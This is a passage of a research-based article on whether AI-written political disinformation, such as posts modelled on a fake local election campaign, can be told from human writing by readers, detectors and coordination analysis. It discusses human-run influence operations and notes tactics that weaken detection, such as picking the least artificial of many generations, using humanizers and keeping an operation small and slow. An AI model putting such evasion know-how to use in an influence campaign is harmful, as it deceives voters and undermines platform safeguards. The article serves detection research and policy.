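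The researchers also edited the MP texts in a way that may have hidden the human writers' advantage. To keep the MP anonymous, they replaced the MP's name and any mention of a party or constituency with placeholders, which removed political and local details that a knowledgeable person might have included. The Vauxhall texts could keep such details, like the human writer's reference to the original May election.

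But the participants were not especially well placed to check those details. They were required to live in London, a city of about nine million people, but not specifically in Vauxhall. Most of them could miss a local error that might give a post away to the residents whose votes the operation is trying to stop.

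## What later studies and real campaigns show

Llama 3 and Gemini outscored DisElect's human texts in two experiments, but researchers imitating residents wrote those texts, and real residents' writing might have scored higher. Later studies have compared AI writing with posts by real social media users, and one of them used Llama 3.

### Newer models and real posts

In two experiments published in the journal *PNAS* in November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University showed 1,122 people pairs of posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. Each pair combined one of 696 posts by social media users with one of 1,690 AI-written imitations, and participants had to pick out the AI post. They were right 58.6% of the time, according to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), and did better on posts from TikTok than on posts from X. They were also more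 likely to mistake negative posts for human ones. DisElect's posts and replies are mostly complaints, so this tendency would help them pass as human.

Picking the AI post from a pair is easier than judging a single post, because the reader can compare the two and knows that exactly one is AI. A standard model of such choices assumes that each text gives the reader a noisy impression of how artificial it is, and that the reader picks the one with the stronger impression. An unbiased reader's accuracy on single posts is then

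single-post accuracy = Φ(z(pair accuracy) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. A score of 58.6% on pairs corresponds to about 56% on single posts.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, criticises the researchers in SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) for assuming that people wrote the "human" posts they collected. He considers Botometer, a program that looks for automated accounts, a very poor check. Even a perfect check on accounts would miss a real person who asked a chatbot to write a post. The objection is sound but probably doesn't change the result much. If 20% of the "human" posts were really AI and participants did no better than chance on those pairs, their accuracy on the other pairs would be (0.586 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8, or about 61%.

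Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the model with the highest humanness in the DisElect study, in *The Collective Turing Test*. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one generated, with the same length and structure. Participants identified the real discussion 66% of the time when the other was by GPT-4o and 56% of the time when it was by Llama 3. Llama 3's text was again hard to spot, but it no longer seemed more human than real people's writing. This would be expected if DisElect's human texts were weak, although the topics and format also differed.

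More recent models aren't necessarily harder to spot. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 48.9% of the posts altered by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 37.2% of those altered by a small downloadable version of Google's Gemma 3. The figures show that participants had some ability to tell altered posts from human-written ones, although the researchers conclude that readers do not notice the alteration. Excluding "don't know" answers, participants called 50% of the AI-altered posts human, compared with 75% of the human-written ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be the average of 50% and 75%, or about 63%.

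Loth, Kappes and Pahl reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Humans Tell?*. They asked 1,054 people to rate fragments of news on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The AI fragments came from six models, five of which were also in the DisElect study. The average rating for every model was close to the midpoint, and the researchers found no significant difference between the ratings of AI and human text. But about 98% of the fragments were AI-written. If the judgements followed the same split, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a gap as small as the one in the Georgetown study. The counts also conflict, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgements.

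Participants in that study improved over their first 15 to 20 fragments and got worse after about 30. Each DisElect participant judged 120 texts, so tiredness may have lowered their accuracy too.

Average scores could hide a minority of readers who are much better at recognizing AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite work by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer in which AI experts successfully detected it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, self-reported familiarity with fake news predicted accuracy, but the correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

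The Reddit study is weaker evidence of skill than it first seems. Bouleimen and colleagues asked how the 58 participants who scored at least 80% had spotted the AI, and about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. But participants made only about six judgements each. If they had all had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about a quarter of them, or roughly 50 people, would have scored that high by luck.

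### What software can detect

Software can detect differences between human and AI writing that readers miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell human from AI replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. People wrote half of the replies, and nine downloadable models, most of them small, wrote the other half. When the models were given a description of the user they were imitating, the program was right at least 85% of the time.

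The researchers then tried to make the replies sound more human, for instance by generating 20 versions of each and keeping the least artificial one. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, still well above readers' accuracy in the Georgetown and Reddit studies. X was the hardest platform for the classifier, as it was for the Georgetown participants. Replies from a larger model were no harder to tell from human ones.

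The replies that were hardest to detect also tended to differ more in meaning from what the real user had written. That matters to a social scientist simulating real people, but less to an operator, who doesn't need to reproduce anyone's opinion. The researchers had also trained the classifier on the same kind of reply from the same models, an advantage that a platform might lack.

Some commercial detectors are far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and a free detector based on the RoBERTa model on 1,992 passages by people and by four language models current in 2025. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text from a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI writing. The other detectors were much less reliable in those cases.

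Those passages were news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, not social media posts. In a 2026 analysis cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Jaeho Lee of the research institute Epoch AI found that detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. They may also miss posts written in the voice of a local resident.

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when AI text is rare. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, sharing patterns, and spreaders of multimodal AI-generated content*, estimated that AI had generated 1.4% of the texts they sampled from X during the 2024 US election. At that rate, 10,000 posts would include 140 written by AI. A detector that correctly classified 80% of AI posts and 80% of human posts would catch 112 of those 140, but would also flag 1,972 human posts, so about 95% of its flags would be wrong.

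Jabarian and Imas propose a strict limit of 0.5% on false alarms, which only Pangram could meet without missing much AI text. A detector at that limit would wrongly flag 49 human posts, so even if it caught all 140 AI posts, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. False alarms also inflate estimates of how common AI text is. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human posts would put the AI share at 1% in a sample with no AI text.

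### Judging many posts together

A platform can detect an operation without classifying every post correctly. Suppose its detector flags 80% of AI posts and 20% of human ones. Among 200 human posts about a polling date, it would flag 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 (√(200 × 0.2 × 0.8)). If an operation had written 50 of the 200, it would flag 70 on average (50 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.2). That is more than five standard deviations above normal, a strong sign of an operation even if the platform didn't know which posts were fake. If the operation had written only five, the average would be 43, which would look like ordinary variation.

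The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent and that its false alarm rate is stable. A burst of real posts in an unusual style could also raise the count. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that unreliable classifiers can reveal campaigns, provided that a large amount of artificial content spreads at the same time. A small, slow operation could therefore go undetected.

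*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combined a detector's results by time, user and topic. In tests that embedded GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, this method identified the artificial campaigns. The best detector in the tests used RoBERTa, although Jabarian and Imas had judged a RoBERTa detector unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about single texts.

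Grimme applied the method to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI text and coordinated activity. This is weaker evidence than the tests, because nobody has a full list of the real campaigns to check it against. The amount of AI text would also rise if ordinary users started writing their posts with AI.

Investigators can also look at how accounts behave together, without relying on the writing. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns that posed as grassroots movements on several continents and found very similar patterns. It argues that people paid to pose as activists have little reason to build distinctive personas or vary their behaviour between accounts. Language models weaken part of that argument because they make distinctive personas easy to write, but the operator still has to get many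 accounts to push the same message.

In *Manufactured debate* (2026), the journalists Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues looked for this kind of coordination in at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine European news outlets. They found bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam. Iran drew more coordinated activity than any other topic. Coordination can expose an operation whether people or language models write its comments.

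Careless operators leave clearer evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used leaked prompt instructions and repeated text to work out how an AI-driven influence campaign generated its material.

### Whether passing as human changes opinions

In at least one real operation, AI-written news got past editors. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write stories under their names. According to Ahmed, they aimed almost 100 fabricated stories at small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets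 to publish.

DisElect prompted models for only two sentences of each article, so this is better evidence that models can write a convincing full-length story. But a count of published articles doesn't measure how many editors rejected the stories or how many people read them.

The same operatives also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention. These comments resemble DisElect's posts and replies, the stages where most models scored highest for humanness. Readers can believe a person wrote a comment and still ignore it. One case can't establish that such comments usually fail, and OpenAI can only observe people who use its own models, so its report would not include an operator running a downloaded model.

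*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people that AI wrote a message changes how persuasive it is. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans were surveyed about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, using messages labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved views by almost 10 points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

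For messages like these, passing as human seems to add little. A reader can weigh an argument about college sport without knowing who made it. But a Vauxhall resident's complaint about a new voting date is evidence of local anger only if the resident exists. *When Detection Fails* (2025) argues that a flood of posts taking one side can change people's beliefs because people tend to follow a crowd and want social acceptance. Labelling every such post as AI would reveal that the crowd was fake. Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on policy arguments, not on a fake crowd. They also measured opinions, but a false voting date can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions.

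Evidence from actual elections is indirect. *Don't Panic Yet* reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. It argues that campaigns struggle to reach their target audiences and to persuade people in large numbers, and that voters' personal and economic circumstances matter more than AI-generated content. The low share of AI text that Chen and colleagues estimated on X fits this view. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* also supports it, finding from the browsing records of 1,069 American adults that the share of people visiting untrustworthy sites continued to decline. But models have improved greatly since 2024, and national figures could easily miss an operation aimed at one town, the kind DisElect modelled.

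AI text might also damage trust in elections without changing anyone's vote. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,003 US adults and then another 1,059 during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both surveys, people who thought they had seen more AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the election. Suspecting AI may have lowered their confidence, or people who already distrusted elections may have been quicker to suspect it.
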